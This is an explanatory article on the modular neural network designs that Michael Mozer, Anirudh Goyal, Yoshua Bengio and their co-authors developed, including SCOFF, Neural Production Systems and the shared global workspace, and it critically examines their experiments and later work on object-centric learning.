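# Michael C. Mozer's work with Yoshua Bengio and Anirudh Goyal on modular neural networks

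## What problem were these networks meant to solve, and what did they borrow from cognitive science?

A modular neural network consists of separate parts, called modules, that each have their own state or parameters and exchange only limited information. Between 2020 and 2023, the cognitive scientist Michael C. Mozer worked on four such designs with the machine-learning researchers Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio and a changing group of co-authors. They based the modules largely on theories of human perception, memory and attention.

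Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2020) point out in *Object Files and Schemata* that a network that predicts the next frame of a video game may predict one enemy's path correctly and still get another enemy of the same type wrong. A person who has worked out how one ghost in Pac-Man moves does not have to learn this again for another ghost, but the network may have to because of the way it stores what it has learned.

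The usual choice for this task is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At step *t* it computes

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state and $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters, which stay the same at every step. (The LSTM and the GRU, two names that recur in this work, are recurrent networks with extra gates that control how much of the old state survives.) An ordinary recurrent network is monolithic: a single hidden state holds the position and health of every enemy, and a single set of parameters updates all of it at once. Nothing in the equation marks out which numbers belong to which enemy. So nothing obliges the network to apply the same rule of motion to both, and training may have to teach the rule twice.

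The missing ability is systematic generalization, which means applying learned knowledge consistently to new objects, new numbers of objects or new combinations. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, trace the idea to linguistics, where the meaning of a new combination of words follows from the meanings of the words. They include combinations that have zero probability under the training distribution. People handle such combinations when they follow a science fiction story about events that could not happen. An ordinary test set cannot measure this ability because it comes from the same distribution as the training set. For example, a perfect score on unseen frames with three enemies does not show how well a network would handle five.

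Goyal and Bengio judged in 2020 that more data and more computing power were important but would not be enough without additional inductive biases. An inductive bias is an assumption that leads a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For example, convolutional networks, the standard design for images, apply the same filter at every position, so they need not learn separately to detect an edge on the left and an edge on the right. In the abstract of a talk at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, *Inductive Biases for Higher-Level Cognition Deep Learning*, Goyal (2020) complained that most models have the wrong bias for worlds like video games. They assume that everything interacts with everything, whereas the processes in such worlds run more or less independently and only occasionally affect one another.

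Goyal and Bengio proposed drawing better assumptions from human thought, particularly the slow, deliberate, verbalizable kind that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2, as opposed to the fast and habitual System 1. They suggest assuming, among other things, that knowledge takes the form of generic rules over abstract variables, that each rule involves only a few variables, and that changes in the world usually have a local cause. They concede that even a good assumption may help less on very large datasets, and that how to combine these assumptions efficiently in one system was still mostly unknown. If they are right about large datasets, such designs should look best in small experiments with limited data, and most of the experiments in the four papers are of this kind.

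### The researchers

Goyal worked at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, when the first three papers appeared, and had moved to Google DeepMind by the time the fourth, *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Träuble, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), came out. Bengio, of Mila and the University of Montreal, is a pioneer of deep learning and co-authored the 2014 work on machine translation that brought soft attention into wide use.

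Mozer came to the subject from psychology. Academic Tree's *Michael C. Mozer* lists a 1987 thesis, *The Perception of Multiple Objects*, written at the University of California, San Diego, under the cognitive scientist Don Norman. After earning the doctorate, which was in cognitive science, Mozer held a postdoctoral fellowship with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, spent some thirty years as a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, and then moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. BIFOLD's *Mike Mozer*, an undated profile page from a Berlin research institute, gives the affiliation as Google DeepMind. In *Mike Mozer*, a Colorado profile page, Mozer divides this research into "human optimization", software that helps people learn, remember and decide, and "cognitively informed machine learning", algorithms that draw on what is known about human perception and thought.

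The joint papers cite two of Mozer's earlier works. In one of them, *A Connectionist Symbol Manipulator That Discovers the Structure of Context-Free Languages*, Mozer and Das (1992, usually cited as 1993) built a neural network with a stack as external memory. The network reads a string of symbols, and when it recognizes a pair that belongs together, it replaces both on the stack with a single symbol, much as a reader might treat "the hairy fly" as one noun phrase inside a longer one. It learned several simple grammars from examples of correct and incorrect strings. Mozer and Das noted that the network's behaviour was easy to interpret because it had only one layer of adjustable weights, and ease of interpretation was also hoped for in the joint papers.

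The other work is Michael Colagrosso and Mozer's *Theories of Access Consciousness* (2005). Access consciousness is the availability of information in the mind for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Mozer had also worked on neural networks that operate by rules. ML Anthology's bibliography *Mozer, Michael* lists papers on the subject with Clayton McMillan and Paul Smolensky from 1991 and 1993.

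Goyal and Bengio wrote at length about System 2 and the global workspace in a paper of their own, so it would be a guess to credit Mozer with the cognitive science in the joint papers and the others with the machine learning.

### Three theories of human cognition

The idea of the object file comes from vision research that Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs published in 1992. In *Probing the language of perception*, Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026) describe it as a perceptual representation that keeps referring to one object over time and holds the features that the viewer sees now or saw recently. When a fly disappears behind a lamp and comes out on the other side, the viewer sees the same fly because a single file stayed open while it was hidden. *Perceived Object Continuity and Spontaneous Retrieval of Features from an Inhibited Object* summarizes the theory as saying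 that attention to an object triggers an automatic process of "reviewing", which can bring back features of something seen earlier if the visual system takes the two to be the same object.

An object file records the current state of one object, but not how objects of that kind behave. For that knowledge, Goyal and colleagues borrowed another term from cognitive science, the schema. In their network, SCOFF ("schema / object-file factorization"), each object file is a slot, a vector reserved for the state of one object, and a schema is a reusable set of parameters that determines how such a state changes. Two ghosts in a video game, for example, have separate object files but share the same schemata.

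SCOFF borrows the idea of an object file fairly loosely. Psychologists are still working out what a human object file contains. Caulfield and colleagues found that people reported the feature that made an object stand out from its neighbours less precisely than its other features. They suggest that people use the distinguishing feature to pick out the object, while the other features are processed more precisely in memory. SCOFF has no built-in division between these two kinds of feature.

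Production systems were used in the symbolic AI and cognitive modelling of the 1980s, particularly by John Laird and John Anderson. They store knowledge as production rules, each with a condition and an action, and keep current facts in a working memory. A rule for adding columns of figures might have the condition "the digits in this column sum to more than nine" and the action "carry one to the next column". The system compares the conditions with working memory, chooses one of the matching rules, and carries out its action. The action usually changes working memory, which may satisfy another rule's condition.

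In *Neural Production Systems* (2021), Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues borrow four properties of production rules from an account by Marsha Lovett and Anderson. Rules are modular, so a programmer can add or delete one without changing the rest. They are abstract, because their conditions contain variables that any suitable entity can fill, just as a function for adding two integers accepts any two integers. They are sparse, because each involves only a few entities. They are also asymmetric, because the action is a consequence of the condition and not the reverse. Classical production systems had little to do with perception and started with the scene already in working memory as symbols. David Touretzky and Hinton built a production system out of neural-network parts in 1988, but they wired it by hand. Didolkar and colleagues wanted a network to learn both the rules and the perception they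 depend on from data.

The third theory is the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of consciousness, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed into a model of the brain. In this theory, many specialized processes run in parallel outside awareness and compete for access to a small shared store, which broadcasts its contents to all of them. Goyal and Bengio illustrate the difference between unconscious and conscious processing with a drive home from the office. The driver can chat with a passenger on a familiar road, but has to ask for quiet when a roadblock appears, because conscious attention can handle only one thing at a time.

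Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, argue that the small size of the shared store is useful. Specialists that communicate through one channel need a common code, because a warning of danger must affect steering in the same way whether it comes from hearing or sight. The paper cites Colagrosso and Mozer for the point that specialists can acquire such a code by training together. This picture of the brain appears in Mozer's earlier work. In the lecture slides *An Information Flow Perspective on Access Consciousness*, Mozer, Mathis and colleagues (2004) divide the cortex into specialized pathways, such as one that turns visual features into strings of letters, and observe that thinking requires several pathways to coordinate. The networks use only this account of how information moves, so they could work well even if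 the theory is wrong about consciousness.

### How a network selects

Each of these theories includes a step of selection. An object file has to find its object in the scene, a rule has to find entities that satisfy its condition, and a few signals have to get into the workspace ahead of the rest. The standard tool for this in neural networks is key-value attention. Every candidate item has two vectors: a key, which serves as its label, and a value, which carries its content. The part of the network that needs information produces a query, a vector of the same length as the keys, and attention compares the query with each key. With the queries as the rows of a matrix *Q*, the keys as the rows of *K* and the values as the rows of *V*, the result is

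$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^T$ contains one matching score for every pair of query and key. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing as the vectors get longer. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. If a query has a score of 2 with the first key and 0 with the second, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 88 percent of the first value plus 12 percent of the second. The weights depend on how well each key matches the query, regardless of the item's position. The same computation can therefore be applied to any item with a suitable key, which is why Goyal and Bengio compare attention to the way a programming language binds variables to the arguments of a function.

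Soft attention always blends its options, and sometimes a blend is useless. A Pac-Man ghost chases the player in its normal state and behaves differently when scared, and a blend of the two rules would not describe its behavior in either state. SCOFF and Neural Production Systems therefore select exactly one schema or rule. This makes training harder, because training relies on measuring how a small change in each parameter would change the error. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change which option scores highest, so the measured effect is zero.

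Both papers get round this with random noise. The network adds to each score $s_j$ a separate random number $\gamma_j$ from the Gumbel distribution, and takes the option with the highest total:

$$i = \mathrm{argmax}_j\,(s_j + \gamma_j), \qquad \gamma_j \sim \mathrm{Gumbel}(0,1).$$

With Gumbel noise added to the scores, each option's probability of winning exactly equals its softmax weight. For scores of 2 and 0, the first option wins about 88 percent of the time. The network uses only the winner to compute its output. When training works backwards from the error, the "straight-through" method replaces the hard choice with a soft mixture, so that the losing options receive a learning signal too. This signal is only approximate, since the network never produced the mixture. Mozer and Das handled a similar difficulty decades earlier by letting a symbol lie partly on the stack.

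### The immediate forerunner

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), who included Bengio but not Mozer, had already built a modular recurrent network that used attention in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*. Their starting example is two balls that move independently nearly all the time and affect each other strongly only when they collide. This kind of independence is hard to represent in a monolithic network. Suppose the world contains *k* unrelated processes and the network divides its hidden state into *k* equal blocks, one for each process. Of the *k*² possible sets of connections between blocks, only the *k* that link a block to itself should be nonzero. Training would have to set the rest to exactly zero, which is (*k* − 1)/*k* of all the connections, or 90 percent with ten processes.

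The 2019 design divides the network into separate modules, each a small LSTM or GRU with its own state and parameters. At every time step, each module forms a query from its state and compares it with the keys of the current input, which include a blank one. The modules compete for the input, and those that put the least weight on the blank become active, up to a fixed number. The active modules read the input, update their states, and then use attention again to collect information from all the modules, including the inactive ones. The inactive modules keep their states unchanged and so act as memory. Goyal and colleagues report that the modules came to specialize and that the network generalized better when some factors differed between training and testing. They also say that beating highly tuned competing models was not their aim.

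The modules in this design are not interchangeable, though, because each has its own parameters and therefore its own fixed dynamics. If one module follows the first enemy and another follows the second, each has to learn separately how enemies move. SCOFF addresses this by moving the parameters out of the modules into a common pool of schemata. Neural Production Systems adds learned rules for interactions between objects. The shared workspace replaces messages between pairs of modules with a common memory, and the discrete key-value bottleneck restricts what passes from a pretrained network to the part that makes the prediction.

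ML Anthology's *Mozer, Michael Curtis* and its companion page for "Mozer, Michael" give the papers' final titles, venues and author orders:

- 2021, International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR): *Factorizing Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Structured, Dynamical Environments*, the final title of *Object Files and Schemata*. Goyal is first author, Mozer last of eight.
- 2021, Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS): *Neural Production Systems*. Goyal is first author, Mozer seventh of eight. A preprint version puts Aniket Didolkar first, with Goyal as an equal contributor.
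- 2022, ICLR: *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. Goyal is first author, Mozer ninth of ten.
- 2023, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML): *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*. Frederik Träuble is first author, Mozer fourth of seven.

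## How do object files, schemata and learned rules predict what objects will do?

SCOFF and Neural Production Systems (NPS) both predict what the objects in a video will do next from the frames so far. SCOFF uses object files and schemata, and NPS adds rules for how one object affects another. Both need an earlier stage that splits the image into objects, and in one of the main tests that stage mattered more than the rules.

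### How SCOFF updates an object

In the Pac-Man example that Goyal and colleagues use to introduce SCOFF, each ghost's object file stores its location and velocity. When a ghost becomes scared, the file keeps these and switches from the schema for normal ghosts to the one for scared ghosts. Goyal and colleagues compare the division between object files and schemata to object-oriented programming, in which each object has its own variables but all objects of a class use the same methods. (Pac-Man is only an illustration. The experiments use simpler videos, a maze and an adding task.)

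At every time step, a convolutional network turns the frame into a grid of feature vectors, one for each position. The object files then compete for regions of this grid. Each object file *k* forms a query $q_k$ from its previous state, and the network compares the query with a key $\kappa_p$ for every position *p*:

$$s_{k,p} = \mathrm{softmax}_k\left(\frac{q_k \cdot \kappa_p}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_k = \sum_p s_{k,p}\,v_p.$$

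The softmax runs across the object files, so their shares of any one position add up to one. If one ghost's file takes 90 percent of a patch of the image, the other files share the remaining 10 percent. This pushes the files towards different parts of the image. File *k* receives the weighted sum $z_k$ as its input.

Next, each object file tries out every schema. A schema *j* is a set of parameters $\theta_j$ for a GRU, and the network computes the state that each schema would produce:

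$$\hat{h}_{t,k,j} = \mathrm{GRU}_{\theta_j}(z_k, h_{t-1,k}).$$

For each object file, the network compares a query from the file's old state with a key from each of these candidate states, adds Gumbel noise to the resulting scores, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. With the paper's default of six object files and four schemata, the network computes 24 candidates at each step and discards 18. The score is a learned guess about which schema fits, since the next frame isn't yet available to check the candidates against.

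Finally, each object file uses attention to collect information from the new states of the other files and adds the result to its own state. One ball's file can then include information about another ball that is about to hit it.

The slots are interchangeable because an object file has no parameters of its own. The parameters that update its state come from a schema, and those that produce its queries, keys and values come from a pool that all the files share. Swapping the contents of slots 1 and 2 would not change the network's prediction, so what it learns about a ghost in slot 1 also applies to a ghost in slot 2. In Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, the 2019 forerunner, the same swap would change the prediction. Even with shared parameters, the network can predict incorrectly if it selects the wrong schema for an object.

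### How well SCOFF generalized

In the simplest experiment, a single ball either accelerated, moved at a constant velocity or took a random walk. After about five frames, SCOFF settled on a different schema for each kind of motion. Goyal and colleagues had given it exactly three schemata, which made this result easier to get, but the number doesn't seem critical. When they supplied ten schemata for videos of several bouncing balls, the network used only three or four and predicted about as well as before. On these videos SCOFF also had lower errors than a GRU and Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, and its advantage grew with the number of balls and with how far ahead it predicted.

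In one task without images, a network reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and has to add up the ones that are marked. Goyal and colleagues trained each network on lists of 50 numbers with two or four marked, and tested it on lists of 200 with up to ten marked. With ten marked numbers, the mean error was 11.36 for an LSTM, 0.89 for Recurrent Independent Mechanisms and 0.054 for SCOFF.

The comparison with the LSTM is a bit misleading, because the longer lists alone were enough to make the LSTM fail. Its error was already 0.87 with only two marked numbers, where both modular networks stayed below 0.001. SCOFF is better compared with Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, which nearly matched it with four marked numbers (0.0014 against 0.0013) and fell behind as the count rose. If these are squared errors, as is usual for this task, always answering 5 would give an error of about 0.83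 with ten marked numbers, so Recurrent Independent Mechanisms did no better there than a constant guess, while SCOFF could still add the numbers.

In the maze test, an agent had to find an object such as a key in a three-by-three arrangement of rooms, seeing only a small patch around itself. It trained in rooms of 6 × 6 squares and was tested in rooms of 10 × 10. The agent succeeded in 82 percent of trials with SCOFF, 56 percent with a GRU, and 74 percent with a larger GRU that had as many parameters as SCOFF. Matching the networks' size therefore removed more than half of SCOFF's apparent advantage. Because SCOFF had only one object file in this test, the test provides evidence about switching between schemata but not about sharing them among objects.

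Goyal and colleagues also tested SCOFF on IntPhys, a benchmark of videos in which balls roll behind a wall and sometimes do something impossible there. They trained SCOFF only on realistic videos and checked whether it assigned a lower likelihood to the impossible ones. They compared it with the benchmark's own model and with a relational memory network, a recurrent network with attention among its memory slots. The table gives the error rates, where guessing would score about 0.5.

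| Impossible event | SCOFF | Relational memory network | Benchmark's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball disappears | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Ball changes shape | 0.35 ± 0.05 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Ball teleports | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.46 ± 0.02 | 0.51 |

SCOFF has the lowest error in every row, but these are averages over three training runs. Its ranges overlap with those of the relational memory network in the first two rows and touch them in the third. An error of 0.42 is also not far from what guessing would give. These 2020 results show a modest improvement on the models of that time.

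### From schemata to rules

In SCOFF, every object file can receive messages from every other file at every step. Graph neural networks, then the usual choice for modelling interactions, have the same property. They represent each object as a node and use one shared network to compute a message in each direction between every pair of nodes. With five balls, that makes 20 messages per step, even if only two balls touch. Didolkar and colleagues argue that connecting every pair is a poor fit when interactions are rare.

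NPS replaces the messages with rules. Each rule *i* has a learned vector $\vec{R}_i$, which serves as its condition, and a small neural network $\mathrm{MLP}_i$, which serves as its action. The slot that a rule changes is the primary slot, $V_p$. It selects a rule *r* by key-value attention with Gumbel noise, and then selects one contextual slot, $V_c$, in the same way. The action reads both slots and changes only the primary one:

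$$V_p \leftarrow V_p + \mathrm{MLP}_r([V_p, V_c]).$$

Suppose three slots hold a red, a blue and a green ball. The network has two ordinary rules and a null rule, which leaves a slot as it is. The red slot's query scores 2.1 with rule 1, 0.4 with rule 2 and 1.0 with the null rule. Noise changes these scores to 2.2, 1.0 and 0.7, so the network selects rule 1. A second query from the red slot scores 0.2 with the red slot itself, 1.7 with the blue slot and 0.5 with the green slot. Noise changes these scores to 0.5, 1.5 and 0.9, so the network selects the blue slot as the context.

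If a slot held only a position and a velocity, the red ball's slot might be (4, 1) and the blue ball's (5, −1), with the balls about to collide head-on. Rule 1's network takes both slots as input and outputs the change (0, −2). The red slot becomes (4, −1), so the red ball has bounced back. The blue ball hasn't bounced yet, because each application of a rule changes only one slot. Real slots are longer vectors, and their entries have no such obvious meaning.

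The model selects a rule using only the primary slot, and its choice of context doesn't depend on which rule won. In the example, it therefore can't check directly that another ball is close when it selects a collision rule. The red slot must already contain some sign of that. Classical production rules are more flexible because one condition can refer to several facts in working memory at once.

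Didolkar and colleagues built two versions of NPS. In parallel NPS, every slot selects a rule at the same time, and the null rule lets some slots stay unchanged. In sequential NPS, the network picks the single best pair of slot and rule, applies the rule, and may repeat this several times within a time step. To compare the two, they calculated the probability that a given slot would change if the network chose at random. This probability is (*N* − 1)/*N* in the parallel version, where *N* is the number of rules including the null rule, and 1/*M* for one sequential application, where *M* is the number of slots. With three rules and three slots, the probability is 2/3 in the parallel version and 1/3 in the sequential one.

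With random choices, the chance that a slot has changed at least once rises to 19/27, or about 70 percent, after three sequential applications, slightly more than in the parallel version. A trained network doesn't choose at random, so its actual rate may differ.

### Do the rules help?

Two toy tasks test whether NPS learns a separate rule for each operation. In the first, the network shifts an image of a handwritten digit up or down, or rotates it left or right. With four rules available, it used a different one for each transformation in all of the roughly 20,000 cases that Didolkar and colleagues counted. But the network receives the name of the transformation as an input, so it only has to learn to match four labels to four rules.

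The other task involves adding or subtracting the coordinates of two points. The network isn't given the operation, but the part that selects the rule receives the correct answer (the part that computes the result does not). The task therefore tests whether NPS can sort finished examples by operation, which is easier than predicting what comes next. With four rules, NPS again learned one for each of the four operations. With five rules, the separation was less clean. Both subtractions went almost entirely to one rule each, but X addition used its main rule in only 360 of 517 cases and Y addition in 335 of 506. Didolkar and colleagues conclude that NPS had recovered all the operations. That is fair as a rough description, but anyone trying to interpret the learned rules would find that about a third of the additions used other rules.

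Shapes Stack is a harder test. The network sees one frame of three stacked objects and has to predict where each will be as the stack falls. The comparison model computes interactions between all pairs of objects. When both models predicted 15 steps, as in training, parallel NPS had an error of 1.250 and the comparison model 1.254, effectively a tie. At 30 steps, the errors were 5.41 and 6.38, averaged over 15 training runs. Parallel NPS's error was about 15 percent lower, though Didolkar and colleagues report the best of several settings for the number of rules. That number mattered more than it had in SCOFF. Both versions of NPS got worse with too many rules as well as with too few. The bottom object, which usually stays put, got the null rule most of the time.

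Didolkar and colleagues trained networks on four bouncing balls and tested them on four and then on six to eight. They scored how well each network grouped the pixels into separate balls, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. SCOFF++ is a version of SCOFF that has only one schema and divides up the image with a better method, slot attention, in which the slots compete for regions over several rounds.

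| Network | Four balls | Six to eight balls |
|---|---|---|
| SCOFF | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SCOFF++ | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Parallel NPS | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Sequential NPS | 0.85 | 0.36 |

Sequential NPS has the highest score in both columns, but that score falls by more than half when balls are added, so it is hard to call this systematic generalization to new numbers of objects. Each figure also averages only two training runs. The largest gain in the table, from 0.28 to 0.84, comes from improving how the network finds the objects, and SCOFF++ achieves it with a single schema. Adding sequential rules raises the score by 0.01 with four balls and by 0.09 with more balls.

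Didolkar and colleagues argue that the better of the two NPS versions depends on how often objects interact. Parallel rules suit stacked objects, which touch constantly, and sequential rules suit balls, which rarely collide. They admit that choosing a version requires knowing the environment in advance, and leave a network that selects the version automatically to future work.

### The comparison with graph neural networks

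Didolkar and colleagues took an existing model that predicted the next state with a graph neural network and replaced that network with NPS. In a simulated world where heavier blocks push lighter ones, NPS predicted better at one, five and ten steps ahead. They gave NPS only one rule, to match the graph network's single set of parameters. This makes the comparison fair and isolates the benefit of changing one slot at a time based on one other slot. But because NPS had only one rule, the result is not evidence that knowledge should be divided into distinct rules.

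The results on Atari games were more mixed. NPS did better than the graph network on average across five games, and in Pong its prediction was the best match for the true next state 44 percent of the time, against 30 percent for the graph network. In Space Invaders, the graph network did better at one step (69 percent against 61), but NPS did better at five and ten steps. Sparse updates may help most over long predictions, because a network that changes every object at every step has more chances to introduce errors that build up. On a test of tracking partly hidden shapes, NPS scored 90.7 and the graph-based model 89.1, with a spread of about 5 points for each, so neither was clearly better.

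Later researchers have questioned whether attention alone is enough to make the rules distinct. In *Compete and Compose*, Lei, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained a similar model, COMET, by making its rules compete. COMET tries every combination of rule and contextual object, checks which one predicted the actual next state most accurately, and updates only the winner. A rule that is slightly better at collisions thus gets more collisions to learn from. Lei and colleagues report that COMET learned recognizable kinds of interaction from images of particles, traffic and team sports, while the models they compared it with, including NPS, did not. One rule can win nearly every time, a problem they reduced by training all the rules equally at first and by choosing winners over several time steps.

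### Finding the objects in the first place

All of these rules operate on slots, so they are of little use if a slot contains half a ball or two balls at once. Sehgal, Grayeli and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem when they built on NPS in *Neurosymbolic Grounding for Compositional World Models*. Slot attention and its successors did not reliably separate the objects, even in a world of simple flat shapes. The researchers switched to Segment Anything, a large pretrained model that outlines the objects in an image, and its outlines matched the true ones perfectly.

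Real photographs are much harder. In *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025), advised by Goyal, Mozer and Bengio, tested how well slot-based models handle them. The models build on DINO, a vision network that learned from images without labels. Slot attention divides DINO's features among a fixed number of slots, and the model is trained to reconstruct the features from the slots. Earlier models left the vision network unchanged during training, but the new one, FT-DINOSAUR, also adjusts it to make objects easier to separate.

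On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, FT-DINOSAUR scored 48.8 out of 100 for telling objects apart, compared with 40.5 for its predecessor and 44.9 for the best version of Segment Anything. Segment Anything's masks fit the objects more closely, scoring 56.9 to FT-DINOSAUR's 36.3. On six datasets that FT-DINOSAUR had not trained on, Segment Anything led by 8.3 points for telling objects apart and 30.7 points for fit. Didolkar and colleagues find these results encouraging because FT-DINOSAUR trained without annotated masks, while Segment Anything trained on more than a billion.

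Two of their findings are less encouraging for anyone who wants to put such an encoder in front of NPS. First, the number of slots has to suit the scene. In an earlier version of the paper, *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024), they report setting the number separately for each dataset to match its expected complexity. This gives the network information about how many objects a scene is likely to contain, although it is supposed to cope with new numbers of objects. Second, the predecessor model's performance on other datasets stopped improving at around 16,000 training images, though they trained it on up to 240,000. *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (2025) attributes this to the frozen vision network, which limits what the slots can learn from it.

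Slot methods have kept improving in 2026. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) set a new record for separating objects without labels by using several layers of the vision network instead of only the last. *Slot-RAE* (2026) reports the best score among unsupervised methods for separating individual objects on another set of photographs, PASCAL VOC. But basic problems remain, such as several slots claiming the same region, which *When Slots Compete* (2026) addresses by merging those slots.

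In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues say they think the field should stop treating separating objects as its main problem. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, FT-DINOSAUR scored 29.9 for how well its masks fit. A segmentation model trained on only 151,000 images scored 63.8, and Segment Anything scored 69.7. Segmentation models can also output as many masks as the scene requires. But a mask only marks where an object is, and NPS needs a vector that describes the object. Sehgal and colleagues got one by running each masked region through a separate image network. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) looks for a suitable vector inside the segmentation model. A model of moving objects also has to keep each slot attached to the same object across frames, which scores on single images don't measure.

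Evidence that separating objects improves performance on later tasks is also limited. Rubinstein and colleagues found a consistent lack of experiments showing that it helps networks learn from fewer examples or identify causes. They showed that isolating the main object makes image classification more reliable when the background is misleading, provided that some method selects the right mask. The most direct support comes from a preliminary study by Kapl et al. (2025), *Object-Centric Representations Generalize Better Compositionally with Less Compute*, which compared ordinary DINOv2 features with slots made from them. The slots did better on unseen combinations of object properties and needed roughly four to eight times less computation in the network that used them. On familiar combinations, the ordinary features did slightly better when given much more computation.

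## What is gained by forcing information through a narrow channel?

The other two designs, the shared workspace and the discrete key-value bottleneck, limit how much information one part of a network can pass to another. Discarding information normally reduces accuracy, so the limit must have a benefit that outweighs this loss.

### How modules share a workspace

The workspace, which replaces direct messages between modules, is a matrix *M* whose rows are memory slots. (These slots hold messages, not the states of objects.) At each step the network applies key-value attention twice, first to write and then to read. For writing, the slots supply the queries and the modules supply the keys and values. With the modules' states as the rows of *R*, learned matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, and the attention formula given earlier, the update is

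$$M \leftarrow \mathrm{Attention}(M W_q,\; R W_k,\; R W_v).$$

The modules' shares of each slot add up to one, so a module can gain influence over a slot only if others lose some. In a stricter version, called top-*k*, only the *k* modules with the highest scores may write to the slot. Gates like those in an LSTM then control how much of the slot's old content is kept.

For reading, the modules supply the queries and the slots supply the keys and values. Each module adds the result to its own state, so with a second set of learned matrices $U_q$, $U_k$ and $U_v$ the update is

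$$R \leftarrow R + \mathrm{Attention}(R U_q,\; M U_k,\; M U_v).$$

Every module reads, including those that did not get to write.

A narrow channel can save a lot of computation. If 100 modules all compare queries and keys with one another, the network makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons. If they communicate through a shared workspace with five slots, it makes 500 comparisons to write to the slots and 500 to read from them, or 1,000 in total. Doubling the number of modules quadruples the number of comparisons without the workspace but only doubles it with the workspace.

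Goyal and colleagues added the workspace to several existing designs, including SCOFF, Recurrent Independent Mechanisms and the Transformer. A Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits its input into pieces and lets each piece attend to all the others. Goyal and colleagues treated each piece as a module. They used workspace theory only as a design idea and do not claim that their networks are conscious.

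### What the workspace improved

Tests on the bouncing-ball videos show how much the workspace's size matters. Goyal and colleagues added workspaces of different sizes to SCOFF and scored how well each version separated the balls, using the same scale as the NPS tests.

| Workspace slots | Grouping score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (SCOFF alone) | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
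| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues take the drop at ten slots as support for limiting capacity. But two slots did worse than no workspace, so the size has to be tuned, much like the number of rules in NPS. The general argument for a small workspace also doesn't explain why the score falls so abruptly between eight and ten slots, from 0.89 to 0.35.

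The gain was much smaller on CATER, a set of videos in which objects move around a grid and sometimes cover one another. The network has to name the square where a target object ends up. A Transformer with a workspace was right 71.3 percent of the time and an ordinary one 70.8 percent, a difference about as large as the spread in each model's results (0.3 and 0.4 points). The workspace also wasn't really a narrow channel in this test. With ten pieces of video and eight workspace slots, it required 160 comparisons by the count above, against 100 for ordinary attention.

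A better test of a narrow channel is deciding whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle. The image has 256 patches, most of them empty, and the workspace has only eight slots, so the number of comparisons falls from about 65,500 to about 4,100. Goyal and colleagues report that the network with the workspace also learned faster and reached a higher accuracy than the ordinary Transformer.

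Forcing information through a few vectors is not enough by itself. The Set Transformer, an earlier design, also does this but scored only 65.3 percent on CATER. The queries that collect its information stay fixed after training, whereas in the shared workspace, what a slot already holds affects what it collects next. When Goyal and colleagues emptied the workspace at every layer, the network took much longer to learn to answer questions about simple images.

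Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the workspace helps a network move from one Atari game to another. They trained Recurrent Independent Mechanisms on one of three games for ten million steps and then on one of twelve others for ten million more, which gives 36 pairs. The median ratio of scores with the workspace to scores without it was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second. They attribute the gains to better transfer and less interference between the games, "presumably" because the modules divided up the knowledge more suitably. But the workspace helped on both games, so the gain on the second may reflect better learning in general rather than better transfer.

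### Do the modules use what they read?

A network with a workspace could score well without using it much. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested this in small modular language models. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the network has to combine the two.

Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu replace the first module's message with its message from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module does not use the message, the network will answer "room". If the message contains the final answer and the second module only passes it on, the network will answer "kitchen". If the second module looks up Bill in its own memory, the network will answer "hospital".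 Their four main models gave this last kind of answer 97 percent of the time. A workspace with slots in the style of Goyal and colleagues passed the same tests.

But He and Wu also trained a model in which one module could read all the facts and the output layer could read the workspace directly. Two copies of this model answered every test question correctly, and when He and Wu blanked out everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. The module that could read all the facts had learned to answer the questions without information from the others. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that modules coordinate through a workspace. In the networks of Goyal and colleagues, modules have no other way to exchange messages, so this kind of bypass is less likely, but a task may still need little communication.

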